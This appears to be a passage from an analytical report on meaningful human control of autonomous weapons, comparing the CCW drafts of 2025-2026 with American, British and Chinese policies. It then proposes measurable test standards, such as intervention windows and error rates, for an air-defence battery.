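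Using averages can cause a similar problem within one place. Suppose a weapon raises equally many alarms in clear weather and in fog. In clear weather, 10% of alarms are wrong and operators fail to stop 20% of those. In fog, 50% are wrong and operators fail to stop 60% of those. Multiplying the average rates, 30% and 40%, gives an estimate that 12% of all alarms are wrong and not stopped. The true figure is 16%, the average of 2% in clear weather and 30% in fog. The difference is the covariance between the two rates, which is positive when wrong alarms are more common in the conditions where operators miss a larger share of them.

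Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the radio link fails on 5% of missions, and the weapon strays outside its geographic boundary on 5%. If the failures are independent, both happen on one mission in 400. If a jammer causes both failures by blocking radio and satellite navigation, they may happen together on one mission in 20. On those missions, the crew cannot call the weapon back when it has left the area that planners checked.

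Reviewers can reduce this error by testing the weapon, crew and setting together, for example by having trained operators handle realistic numbers of alarms in fog and under jamming. They would then measure the share of wrongful strikes directly, instead of multiplying results from separate tests.

### Which criteria are minimum conditions

Of the three criteria, basic knowledge of the weapon comes closest to being necessary for every use. Commanders choose the place, time limit and crew based on what designers and testers tell them, so if that information is wrong, those choices may be wrong too. How much a commander has to know depends on the limits on place and time. Knowing the weapon's range and endurance may be enough in an empty desert, but not in a town.

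Time to intervene is a minimum requirement only where safety depends on a person stopping the strike. In that case, a veto that comes too late should not count as human control. Crews do not need a veto if they chose the target themselves and the weapon arrives before much can change, as with a catapult or an AMRAAM air-to-air missile.

Users can more freely trade how long a weapon runs unsupervised against where it is used. In the earlier model of civilian arrivals, a weapon can run unsupervised ten times as long at the same risk if civilians arrive a tenth as often, though in busy places the permitted time may still be only seconds.

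For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the place of use must also meet a minimum standard, because supervision can't realistically make up for one where most alarms are false. Better design can lower that standard by reducing the rate of false alarms, provided that testers have confirmed the rate under the conditions where the weapon will be used. Operators' skill can't lower it nearly as far, since even excellent operators can stop only the errors they have time to judge.

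Reviewers should therefore first check whether a weapon meets all the minimum conditions for the particular place and mission, since the result may differ from one mission to the next. They should weigh its strengths against its weaknesses only if it meets them all.

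## What draft treaty texts and national policies require

Official texts on autonomous weapons address time, environment and skill, but rarely give figures. A rule can set a number, such as a maximum of two hours in flight. It can impose a duty without a number, such as requiring a weapon to stop attacking when it leaves its area. Or it can state only an aim, such as having states limit how long weapons run. The CCW draft of December 2025 and the American, British and Chinese policies contain duties and aims, but set no maximum duration or area and no minimum time for an operator to decide.

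### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 the CCW expert group (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. The provisional version of 18 December 2025 opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

The draft's main rule on human control is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects within international law. It lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this, including:

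- limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously;
- allowing timely deactivation "and/or" giving the weapon a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- preventing the weapon from significantly modifying the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
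- keeping the weapon inside a defined perimeter and restricting it to military objects.

The words "and/or" weaken the second measure. A state could comply by fitting a self-destruct timer, even if nobody could abort an attack before the timer ran out. The draft doesn't specify how soon the timer must act, and it doesn't require that operators have enough time to decide.

A stricter rule prohibits using a weapon if its effects in the circumstances of its use "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This sets a minimum condition for the environment but no threshold, so a commander and a critic could still disagree about whether a particular town meets it.

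On skill, the draft calls for testing with realistic simulations, training for operators and the chain of command, and understandable interfaces. States should also prevent automation bias "as much as possible". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the interface and training measures in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) because they help users understand how a weapon functions. In its *Box IV* (2026) statement, the coalition asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the measures on reviews, testing and training. The phrase implies the measures go beyond what the law requires, whereas the campaign wants to turn the text into a binding treaty.

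### What changed by September 2026

UNODA lists a draft final report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September. The group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September, which Sari, on EJIL: Talk!, calls a significant diplomatic breakthrough. In debate the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

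The table sets the clauses of the December draft against what the chair and delegates said about the later text.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Statements about the later text |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, area, number of engagements | States should limit them | Limits on scale, duration and area were still under discussion in the final session |
| Target types | Military objects only | The group removed a similar limit before the final session |
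| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or a self-acting mechanism | Not among the gaps that France listed |
| Changes to the mission by the weapon itself | No significant change without human intervention | France listed this limit as missing |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant modifications | France listed these reviews as missing |
| Testing | Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations | France listed the technical characteristics of tests as missing |
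| Interfaces | Understandable | Not among the gaps that France listed |
| Training | States should ensure that people understand the weapon | The chair changed this to ensuring that people *can* understand it |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |

France's delegate was naming topics for further work, not comparing the two texts line by line, so a clause missing from France's list may still have changed. The limits on duration and area probably survived in some form. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told the group on 3 September that one of the control measures was essentially the 2023 report's wording with some clarification. The 2023 conclusions already included a request that states restrict duration and area.

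The limit on changes to the mission would have required designers to stop a weapon from, for example, extending its own search area when it found no targets. It seems to have been dropped very late. In a statement before the final meeting on 4 September, recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye's delegate still referred to a paragraph on mission parameters and said it did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised. A week later, France said the limit was absent.

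The gap on modified weapons may matter more in practice. A software update can change how often a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, so a weapon that has passed its legal review may behave quite differently after an update. The United States agreed that the group had not had time to settle when and how states should review such modifications. States bound by Article 36 may already have to review major modifications, but they can disagree about which updates count as major.

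In den Bosch said the wording on training was changed because understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true, but the change lowers the requirement. A force could comply by giving its operators a clear manual, even if few of them could describe how the weapon fails.

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

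The main rule also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording, according to another United Nations transcript, but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate said that humans can do so "directly or indirectly". If indirect control is enough, a state can argue that limits set before launch satisfy the rule, as McFarland's account of software would suggest. The rule then gives little support to Sharkey's demand that a person deliberate about each target. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying judgement and control, which might have settled whether indirect control is enough.

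### Two more years of drafting

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how work should continue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the group's report understated its progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that on 20 November the UN arms conference decided to continue drafting rules in the expert group until 2028. The states could not agree to negotiate a new protocol, and they left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes the result as a minimal consensus among the convention's 128 parties. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short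 of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. Even if all of them are parties to the CCW, which would make them about three quarters of its parties, they cannot outvote the rest, because the CCW decides by consensus and will still do so in 2028.

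### Why states disagree

According to the United Nations, Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to have humanitarian advantages. It accepts that people must control them, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

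Leaving the method to each state has some merit, since a warship and an infantry platoon need different arrangements. But it also lets a state count almost any arrangement as human control, including Hawley's "warm body" at the console.

The United States delegate wanted the group to spend several years, with more sessions per year, working out how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The delegate also proposed subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about how states meet their obligations. An earlier American paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), describes the Pentagon's policy as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". It adds that the machine need not judge whether something is a military objective, because people can ensure lawful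 use in other ways. A treaty that required a person to choose every target would overturn that policy, which helps to explain why the United States resists stricter rules.

Türkiye objects to a binding instrument and to treating the group's work as a step towards one. Its delegate said that any "must" in the text reflected only obligations that a state already had. This matters for weapons reviews because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I and so has no treaty duty under Article 36. The delegate also wanted to protect legitimate research and industry, and rejected any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data. Without access to these, outsiders may find it harder to check designers' work, even if states agree on what designers should do.

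Austria wants negotiations on a protocol that draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. It argues that the technology is advancing too fast for further delay and that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. It also predicted that another discussion-only mandate would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week.

With more discussion, experts could make progress on the testing and modified-weapons clauses, where the United States and France both see unfinished technical work. Technical expertise will not settle the dispute over the paragraph on manufacture, which was dropped because states disagreed about whether the text should sound like a treaty.

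The ICRC warned states at the conference that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control. It wants a treaty that adds to existing law, mainly because it is concerned about predictability and surrender. Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty, and argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for an attack without meaningful human control over the weapon.

Some states seek a compromise. Switzerland prefers a binding instrument but would accept a mix of legal rules and political commitments. India supports continued deliberation and suggests that states compare how they apply the agreed elements nationally. This could expose weak national rules, but only if states publish enough detail for others to judge them.

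### The American directive

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 binds the US Department of Defense but not other states. It covers the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (text annotated by Scharre, 2023). It applies to lethal and non-lethal weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

The directive requires enough testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. If jamming blocks contact with the operator, a weapon about to exceed its limits therefore has to stop. This hold default applies only at the limits of the authorised time and area, so the weapon may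 keep attacking without a link until it reaches them.

The limit also depends on what the commander intends. A commander who intends a munition to search for ten hours can comply as fully as one who allows ten minutes. Humanitarian law may forbid the longer search in a busy town, but the directive itself sets no maximum search time.

Its testing requirement is stricter than the CCW draft's. The weapon must function as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures, including decoys and jamming. Changes to a weapon can require new tests. But the rule sets no number for "sufficient confidence", so testers can't tell from it whether 300 trials without a failure are enough or whether they need 30,000.

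Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A clear status display could prevent the kind of confusion that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 shootdown. But the requirement doesn't guarantee time to intervene, because a munition with clear controls before launch can comply even if nobody can recall it afterwards.

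The directive requires training that teaches commanders and operators what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including under enemy interference. The military services must review this training periodically. The directive does not set a pass mark for catching errors or a maximum number of weapons per operator, so two units with very different workloads could both comply.

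Many autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 version of the directive added what Scharre calls the "bureaucratic machinery" to support these reviews. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review if they defend crewed ships and bases against objects such as incoming missiles, but its other requirements still apply. The exemption makes sense for a Phalanx on the open ocean, but the Patriot accidents show that it is harder to justify for a battery in crowded airspace.

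### The British directive on AI

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, and puts into practice five principles the ministry adopted in 2022. These concern effects on people, human responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability.

The principle most relevant to human control is responsibility, which requires clearly defined means for people to control a system throughout its life. A project team must therefore be able to explain who controls the system and how. The principle does not specify whether control rests with an operator who has two minutes to veto each strike or a planner who sets an area and a timer.

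The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This requires some human involvement, but the word "context" leaves how much to judgement, much as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

JSP 936 is stronger on designers. It requires testing, documentation and risk management throughout a system's life, and makes named senior officers responsible for them. The reliability principle also calls for retesting when a system learns or when a force uses it in a new context. If the ministry applies that strictly, a weapon that passed its trials at sea would need new trials before being used in a city.

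The American and British rules also use different criteria for which weapons they cover. The criterion in Directive 3000.09 is whether the weapon selects targets by itself, whatever technology it uses, while in JSP 936 it is whether the system uses AI. A munition with a simple radar seeker and no AI can therefore fall under the American directive but not JSP 936, although humanitarian law and ordinary weapons reviews still apply to it in Britain.

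### China's acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In a working paper for the CCW expert group in July 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It gave unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics:

1. they are lethal;
2. they operate without human intervention or control throughout the task;
3. nobody can terminate them once they have started;
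4. they kill indiscriminately, regardless of conditions and targets;
5. they can learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with humanitarian law.

China's requirement that operators be able to suspend a weapon at any time is stricter about timing than anything in the American directive. It resembles ICRAC's demand for a way to abort quickly, and it would exclude many fire-and-forget weapons. But China does not specify how much warning the operator must have, so a weapon could satisfy the wording even if its operator had too little time to stop it.

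The ban, by contrast, may be very narrow. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, a state could avoid the ban by adding an off switch or preventing the weapon from learning during use. Few armed forces would want a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and cannot be stopped, since it would endanger their own troops. Many realistic weapons fall between the two categories, because they cannot be recalled but do not attack indiscriminately or learn during use.

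After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

### How the texts compare

In this table, "duty" and "aim" describe each text's wording. Only the American and British documents bind the officials they address. Even a "duty" in a CCW text does not yet bind any state as a treaty would.

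| Text | Time | Environment | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW draft, December 2025 | Aim: limit duration; allow timely deactivation or self-destruction | Duty: no use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited. Aim: a defined perimeter | Aim: testing, training and understandable interfaces |
| CCW report, September 2026, as its chair summarised it | Duty: control and human judgment, with no stated minimum time | Duty: people can understand the anticipated effects in different circumstances | Aim: measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life |
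| US Directive 3000.09 | Duty: finish within the intended time, stop, or ask an operator | Duty: the same for the intended area | Duty: realistic tests, training and clear interfaces |
| UK JSP 936 | Duty: define how people exercise control | Duty: test again for new contexts | Duty: named responsibility, testing and understanding |
| China's working paper, 2022 | Aim: people can suspend the weapon at any time | Aim: no indiscriminate killing | Aim: no learning beyond human expectations |

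The Harpy shows how much the texts can differ. If a commander sent one to search a town for radars for two and a half hours, with no way to recall it, the December draft would let its timer and self-destruct mechanism count as safeguards, but would prohibit the attack if the commander could not anticipate and limit the harm around each possible radar. The American directive would require prior approval of the weapon, realistic tests and an intended time and area, but would leave the choice of the town to the commander and to humanitarian law. JSP 936 might not apply, because a radar seeker need not use AI. Under China's proposal, the Harpy would not be acceptable, because nobody could suspend it, but it probably would not be banned either.

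Austria's worry about divergent national rules is therefore reasonable, at least for weapons that nobody can recall. The same munition could be permitted in one country and prohibited in another without either government breaking its own policy. A common text would reduce these differences only if it did more than require appropriate control, because the American and British policies already require that and still leave commanders very different amounts of freedom.

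## Writing the criteria as measurable technical standards

"Timely deactivation", a phrase from the CCW draft, states an aim. To turn it into a standard, drafters have to add a defined quantity, a test method, a pass level and someone entitled to check the result. For an air-defence battery, the quantity might be the seconds between the first alarm and the crew blocking the launch. Examiners could measure this by feeding the crew false tracks without notice, and pass the battery if the crew blocks the launch in time in 99 of 100 trials. A test office with the power to keep the battery out of service would check the results.

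If drafters leave out one of these, the others become much less useful. One manufacturer may start the clock at the first radar contact and another at the alarm, so their times can't be compared. A crew may meet a strict limit on a quiet morning with an examiner present, then miss it at the end of a night shift. If only the project team sees the results, the only people checking the weapon are the ones with the most to lose from a failed test.

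### Ten seconds for a driver

Cars that drive themselves on motorways already have to meet a standard of this kind. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without input from the driver. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and the 2023 version allows 130 km/h, but only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

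When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it warns the driver to take over. It keeps driving while it waits and must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the warning before beginning this manoeuvre.

The ten-second rule has exceptions. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, the car may start the manoeuvre at once, and if a collision is imminent it brakes or swerves by itself. For a planned event, such as reaching its motorway exit, ten seconds' warning is too short, because the car must be able to stop before the exit even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 while braking at the normal limit of 4 m/s², so the warning has to come at least 520 metres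 before the exit.

The regulation also requires the car to detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a steering movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car warns the driver and, at most 15 seconds later, demands a handover. Manufacturers have to pass an audit, track tests and tests on public roads. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the agency then reviews each approval again before the British government lists a car as self-driving.

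Much of this would suit weapons. The car in effect has a hold default, because it stops if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation also ties each approval to an identification number for the software, so an inspector can tell whether a car still runs the version that passed. A similar number for weapons software would help with the dispute over which updates need a new review.

The ten-second figure itself doesn't transfer to weapons. With the timings in the earlier worked example, a ten-second window would be long enough for only 39% of decisions. A driver taking over also performs a familiar task, while a weapon's operator has to judge whether a target is lawful. As with operational design domains, an enemy would also try to exploit the rule, for example by making a battery's sensors disagree so that the battery held fire against a real missile.

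### A vocabulary for controlling AI

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, applies to AI systems in every field. It requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to a controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A system is in an "out of control state" if it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or execute instructions, which can happen when communications are lost. By this definition, a Harpy is arguably out of control from launch, even if it works perfectly.

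The specification splits a transfer of control into two parts. One controller releases the controls, and another takes them over. Testers could time each part to find which one causes a delay. But ISO/IEC describe the document as primarily guidance, and they say in its introduction only that a transfer should ideally happen within "reasonable" time limits. The controller may also be another machine, so a weapon could meet both conditions with no person in control.

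A weapon that readily accepts instructions may also accept a false abort or a false order to resume firing from the enemy, a problem most civilian systems rarely face. A military standard would need to test whether the weapon rejects forged commands as well as how fast it carries out real ones.

### The American system-safety standard

American engineers assess the hazards of new weapons under MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012. They rate each hazard by severity and probability, and an official of a set rank must accept any remaining risk. The standard also classifies software by how much control it has. Slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, quote the definition of the highest category, "autonomous", as software that controls potentially dangerous hardware "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention". The next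 category covers software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, but the definition doesn't specify how much time.

The category and the severity of the hazard determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that more autonomy calls for more effort. This is a sensible way to distribute work, but it measures effort rather than results, so a team can complete every required task without knowing how often the weapon would mistake an airliner for a missile.

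The severity scale is also too coarse for civilian harm. According to another set of NDIA slides, its top class begins at one death or a $10 million loss, so a hazard that could kill one person gets the same rating as one that could kill everyone on an airliner.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm ordered an update to the standard. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) quotes the order, which includes features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. The more modest changes that Hales lists define civilian harm and require engineers to write any civilian-harm requirements into the weapon's specification and pass them on to subcontractors. An abort function is compulsory only if someone has made it one of those requirements.

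Catalogues list this updated version, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current, but it may be replaced. A working group looked for an outside standard to replace it and rejected the only serious candidate. Hales reports that the candidate had no mandatory risk matrix, no duty to get approval before exposing people to a hazard, and no contractually binding language. It therefore lacked a pass level and someone entitled to check. By October 2024 the group had also found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E itself and was considering a revision (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024).

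The way the standard reaches new weapons has also changed. DeLuca and Vega's slides, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024), describe a guide within the Pentagon's requirements process that treated system safety under MIL-STD-882E as a baseline for weapons. The Pentagon replaced that process in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. A separate engineering instruction also directs project engineers to apply the standard. DeLuca and Vega add that Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for test metrics and safety certification, so there is already an official who could set numerical standards for autonomous weapons.

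### IEEE and NATO

In 2024 a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, part of an international engineering society, published a framework for human decision-making throughout the life of autonomous defence systems. The framework helps a defence ministry work out who must decide what, and at which stage, but it isn't a test that a weapon can pass or fail. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Application of systems engineering on defence programs* (February 2026) is a standard, but it concerns the management of engineering programmes.

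NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, "governability", includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard based on the principles and aimed to finish it that year. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for alliance-wide arrangements for testing AI. Neither the strategy nor the IEEE framework sets a minimum time to intervene or a maximum rate of wrongful strikes. A shared network of test centres could still be valuable, because small member states can't afford to build their own.

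### A draft standard for one weapon

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. A useful standard has to test both kinds of control.

Take a ground-based battery that protects an air base and fires at whatever it classifies as a missile unless its crew stops it, much like a Patriot in automatic mode. A standard for it might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

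| Item | Pass level | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Crews decide in time on at least 99% of alarms | 300 unannounced alarms, none decided late |
| Approved environment | The software mistakes at most 1 in 10,000 friendly or civilian flights for a missile, and at most 1,000 such flights pass during a deployment | 30,000 flights without a mistake |
| Operators | Crews stop at least 90% of wrong alarms and reject at most 5% of correct ones | 61 of the 300 alarms are planted errors. Crews may miss two, and may reject six of the other 239 |
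| Automatic suspension | Within two seconds of leaving the approved conditions, the battery needs approval for each shot | Testers break each condition, alone and in pairs |

The intervention window runs from the first alarm to the last moment the crew can block the launch or destroy the interceptor in flight. Examiners insert test alarms during ordinary shifts, including at night, and record how long the crew and the equipment take. With the timings used earlier, the 99th-percentile requirement means a window of 29 seconds, which is too long for a missile that arrives in 20. The time requirement therefore applies only to tracks slow enough to be aircraft, judged by their measured speed rather than the software's classification.

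Car makers already use percentiles in a similar way. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers estimate what share of drivers could avoid harm after a fault, with thresholds at 90% and 99%. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes applying the car standard in a military setting because MIL-STD-882E, the military safety standard, gives little detail on which safeguards a given risk requires.

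To test the environment item, the army could switch the battery on near a busy air route with its launchers empty. A route with 1,000 flights a day would provide 30,000 test cases in a month. Most would be airliners in level flight, which don't resemble missiles, so testers would also have to fly aircraft in steep descents, in formation and with silent transponders, and count each group separately. These flights can't test enemy deception, so the army could also give a team of specialists a fixed budget and a few months to fool the battery, then report what they achieved and what they spent.

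The operator test uses planted errors, which are alarms where the "missile" is really a friendly aircraft. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. The crews may miss two errors because requiring a perfect score would often fail good crews. Crews that catch 98% of errors would pass a test requiring 29 out of 29 only 56% of the time, but would pass one allowing two misses in 61 about 88% of the time. Both tests give the same confidence that a passing group catches at least 90% of errors. If ten crews share the 300 alarms, the total could obscure a weak crew's performance, so the two misses shouldn't come from the same crew.

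One in five alarms in this test is a planted error, which probably makes crews more suspicious than they would be in months of routine duty. A crew used to such tests may also mistake a real missile for an exercise. Spreading the alarms over many months would help with the first problem, and it would be safer to run the test only where no attack is likely.

Suspension depends on six conditions: the identification codes are loaded, the link to the wider airspace picture works, the number of flights is below the limit, no other radar is close enough to interfere, the software is the approved version, and an attentive operator is at the console. Testers therefore have 6 single failures and 15 pairs to try. A simple program, separate from the recognition software, should check these conditions. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots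 for hazardous sites, recommends such a "governor" between a learned classifier and anything the machine can move. When suspended, the battery must switch to a hold default rather than shut down completely, so that an enemy who jams the link can slow it down but not disarm it.

If a battery just meets every requirement, about one deployment in 90 would still end with a shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft. The software would raise an average of 0.1 wrong alarms in 1,000 flights, and the crew would fail to stop about 11% of them. The limit on flights is essential because the same error rates would lead to an average of 0.45 wrongful shots over the 41,000 coalition flights of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, assuming each flight encountered one battery. Proving that better software alone had reduced that average to below 0.01 would take more than a million flights without a wrong alarm.

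The Patriot accidents suggest which failures the draft would catch. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked codes and communications equipment, so under the draft its crew would have had to approve each shot, but they might well have approved that one. An earlier operator test would more likely have revealed that crews accepted false alarms. In the F/A-18 accident as Hawley describes it, the time requirement wouldn't have applied, because the false missile track was too fast. But the suspension rule would have taken the battery out of automatic mode if the rule had counted neighbouring radars.

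### Objections to fixed numbers

A standard can fix the method and let the numbers vary by weapon, since twenty-nine seconds may be right for this battery but unsuitable for a mine or a swarm. The United Nations regulation more than doubled the permitted speed while keeping its rules for handing control to the driver. For a weapon that nobody can recall, the time requirement would limit how long it may operate unsupervised, and the requirements for the environment would be stricter.

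Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose a more flexible approach in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They argue that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on "unpredictable" weapons doesn't specify how much unpredictability is too much, and that a very unpredictable weapon may be acceptable if it can do almost no harm. They would assess each weapon in its context with a method from climate science. Assessors would consider the hazard (such as the warhead), who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and which safeguards exist. They would then place the weapon in a matrix of severity against likelihood, and a forum of states, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations would decide how much risk to tolerate.

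Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on the legal principles, because states have not agreed on risk levels and any figures could seem arbitrary. Their risk matrix is better than a fixed threshold for comparing very different weapons, and it accounts for people a threshold leaves out, such as those too poor or ill to leave a combat zone. But it is too coarse to serve as a pass/fail test for a weapon. In their illustrative version, serious harm counts as a negligible risk at any likelihood up to 20%, so one chance in 1,000 gets the same rating as one in six.

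Blanchard and colleagues also suggest treating a low likelihood as higher when the evidence for it is weak. The bound from clean trials does this more exactly, because it tightens as the evidence grows. The two approaches therefore work well together, with a risk assessment to decide which harms matter and how much of each is tolerable, and a standard to test whether the weapon stays within those limits. Their proposal to weigh principles such as distinction against the military interest in a weapon fits less well. Proportionality already involves such weighing, but the law forbids directing attacks at civilians whatever the military advantage.

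Secrecy is a harder problem. No army will publish how often its air defences can be fooled, and Türkiye has already rejected any duty to share source code or training data. But outsiders can watch a test without seeing the code. Car makers show confidential documents to an approval authority without publishing them, and a defence ministry could do the same with a security-cleared test office, then publish only the test method and the pass levels. Allies could send observers. This wouldn't convince a rival, who can't know whether an air-defence battery runs the same software in war as in the test. Numerical standards are therefore much more useful within a state or an alliance than for verifying a treaty between adversaries.

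Makers may also design for the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Regulators in Europe and the United States missed this for years, until independent researchers exposed it by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. Weapon testers can likewise compare test results with recordings from real deployments. They can also keep their test flights secret and replace them after each round. They can't remove the problem entirely, because a maker will learn something from every failed test.

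The fourth objection is that a pass mark may make a weapon that states should ban seem acceptable. A standard for weapons that target people could specify how often the software may fail to recognize a surrender, and a manufacturer could then advertise its certificate. One reply is that armies tolerate some rate of error anyway, and publishing the rate lets others challenge it. This is persuasive for the air-defence battery, which most states already accept, but it doesn't answer the ICRC's case against weapons that target people, because part of that case doesn't depend on error rates. States should therefore first settle which weapons to prohibit, and standards bodies should refuse to write pass levels for a type of weapon while its legality is in dispute. Even then, a certificate for one weapon may make the next one easier to accept.

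### Weapons reviews without a treaty

States don't need a new treaty to use such a standard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, and Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it has enough content to enforce rules on autonomous weapons. A technical standard could supply some of that content.

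A ministry could tell its reviewers not to approve an autonomous weapon without a test report on each item. The approval would apply only within the tested limits. The battery would be approved for airspace with up to 1,000 friendly or civilian flights per deployment, and a commander who wanted to use it near a busy airport would have to request a new review. A change in the software's identification number would also require a new review. Each attack would remain subject to humanitarian law, and lawyers would still have to judge whether the weapon is lawful, but they would know how often it fails and in which conditions.

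The ministry can also write the standard into its contracts, so that the manufacturer must pay to repair a battery that fails. Foreign buyers could demand the same test report, which would put pressure on manufacturers in countries without such a rule.

Review is the weak point, because the state that wants the weapon also reviews it. The usual remedy is an independent test office inside the ministry, but governments can weaken it. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, writes that testing must keep pace with autonomy and AI, but in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office's staff cut by about half. The US Army's aviation and missile safety office faces similar pressure. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes that office's efforts to adapt safety certification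 to AI while the Army wants new systems quickly and resources are short. Thirty thousand clean flights take a test team at least a month, and a ministry in a hurry will be tempted to accept 300.
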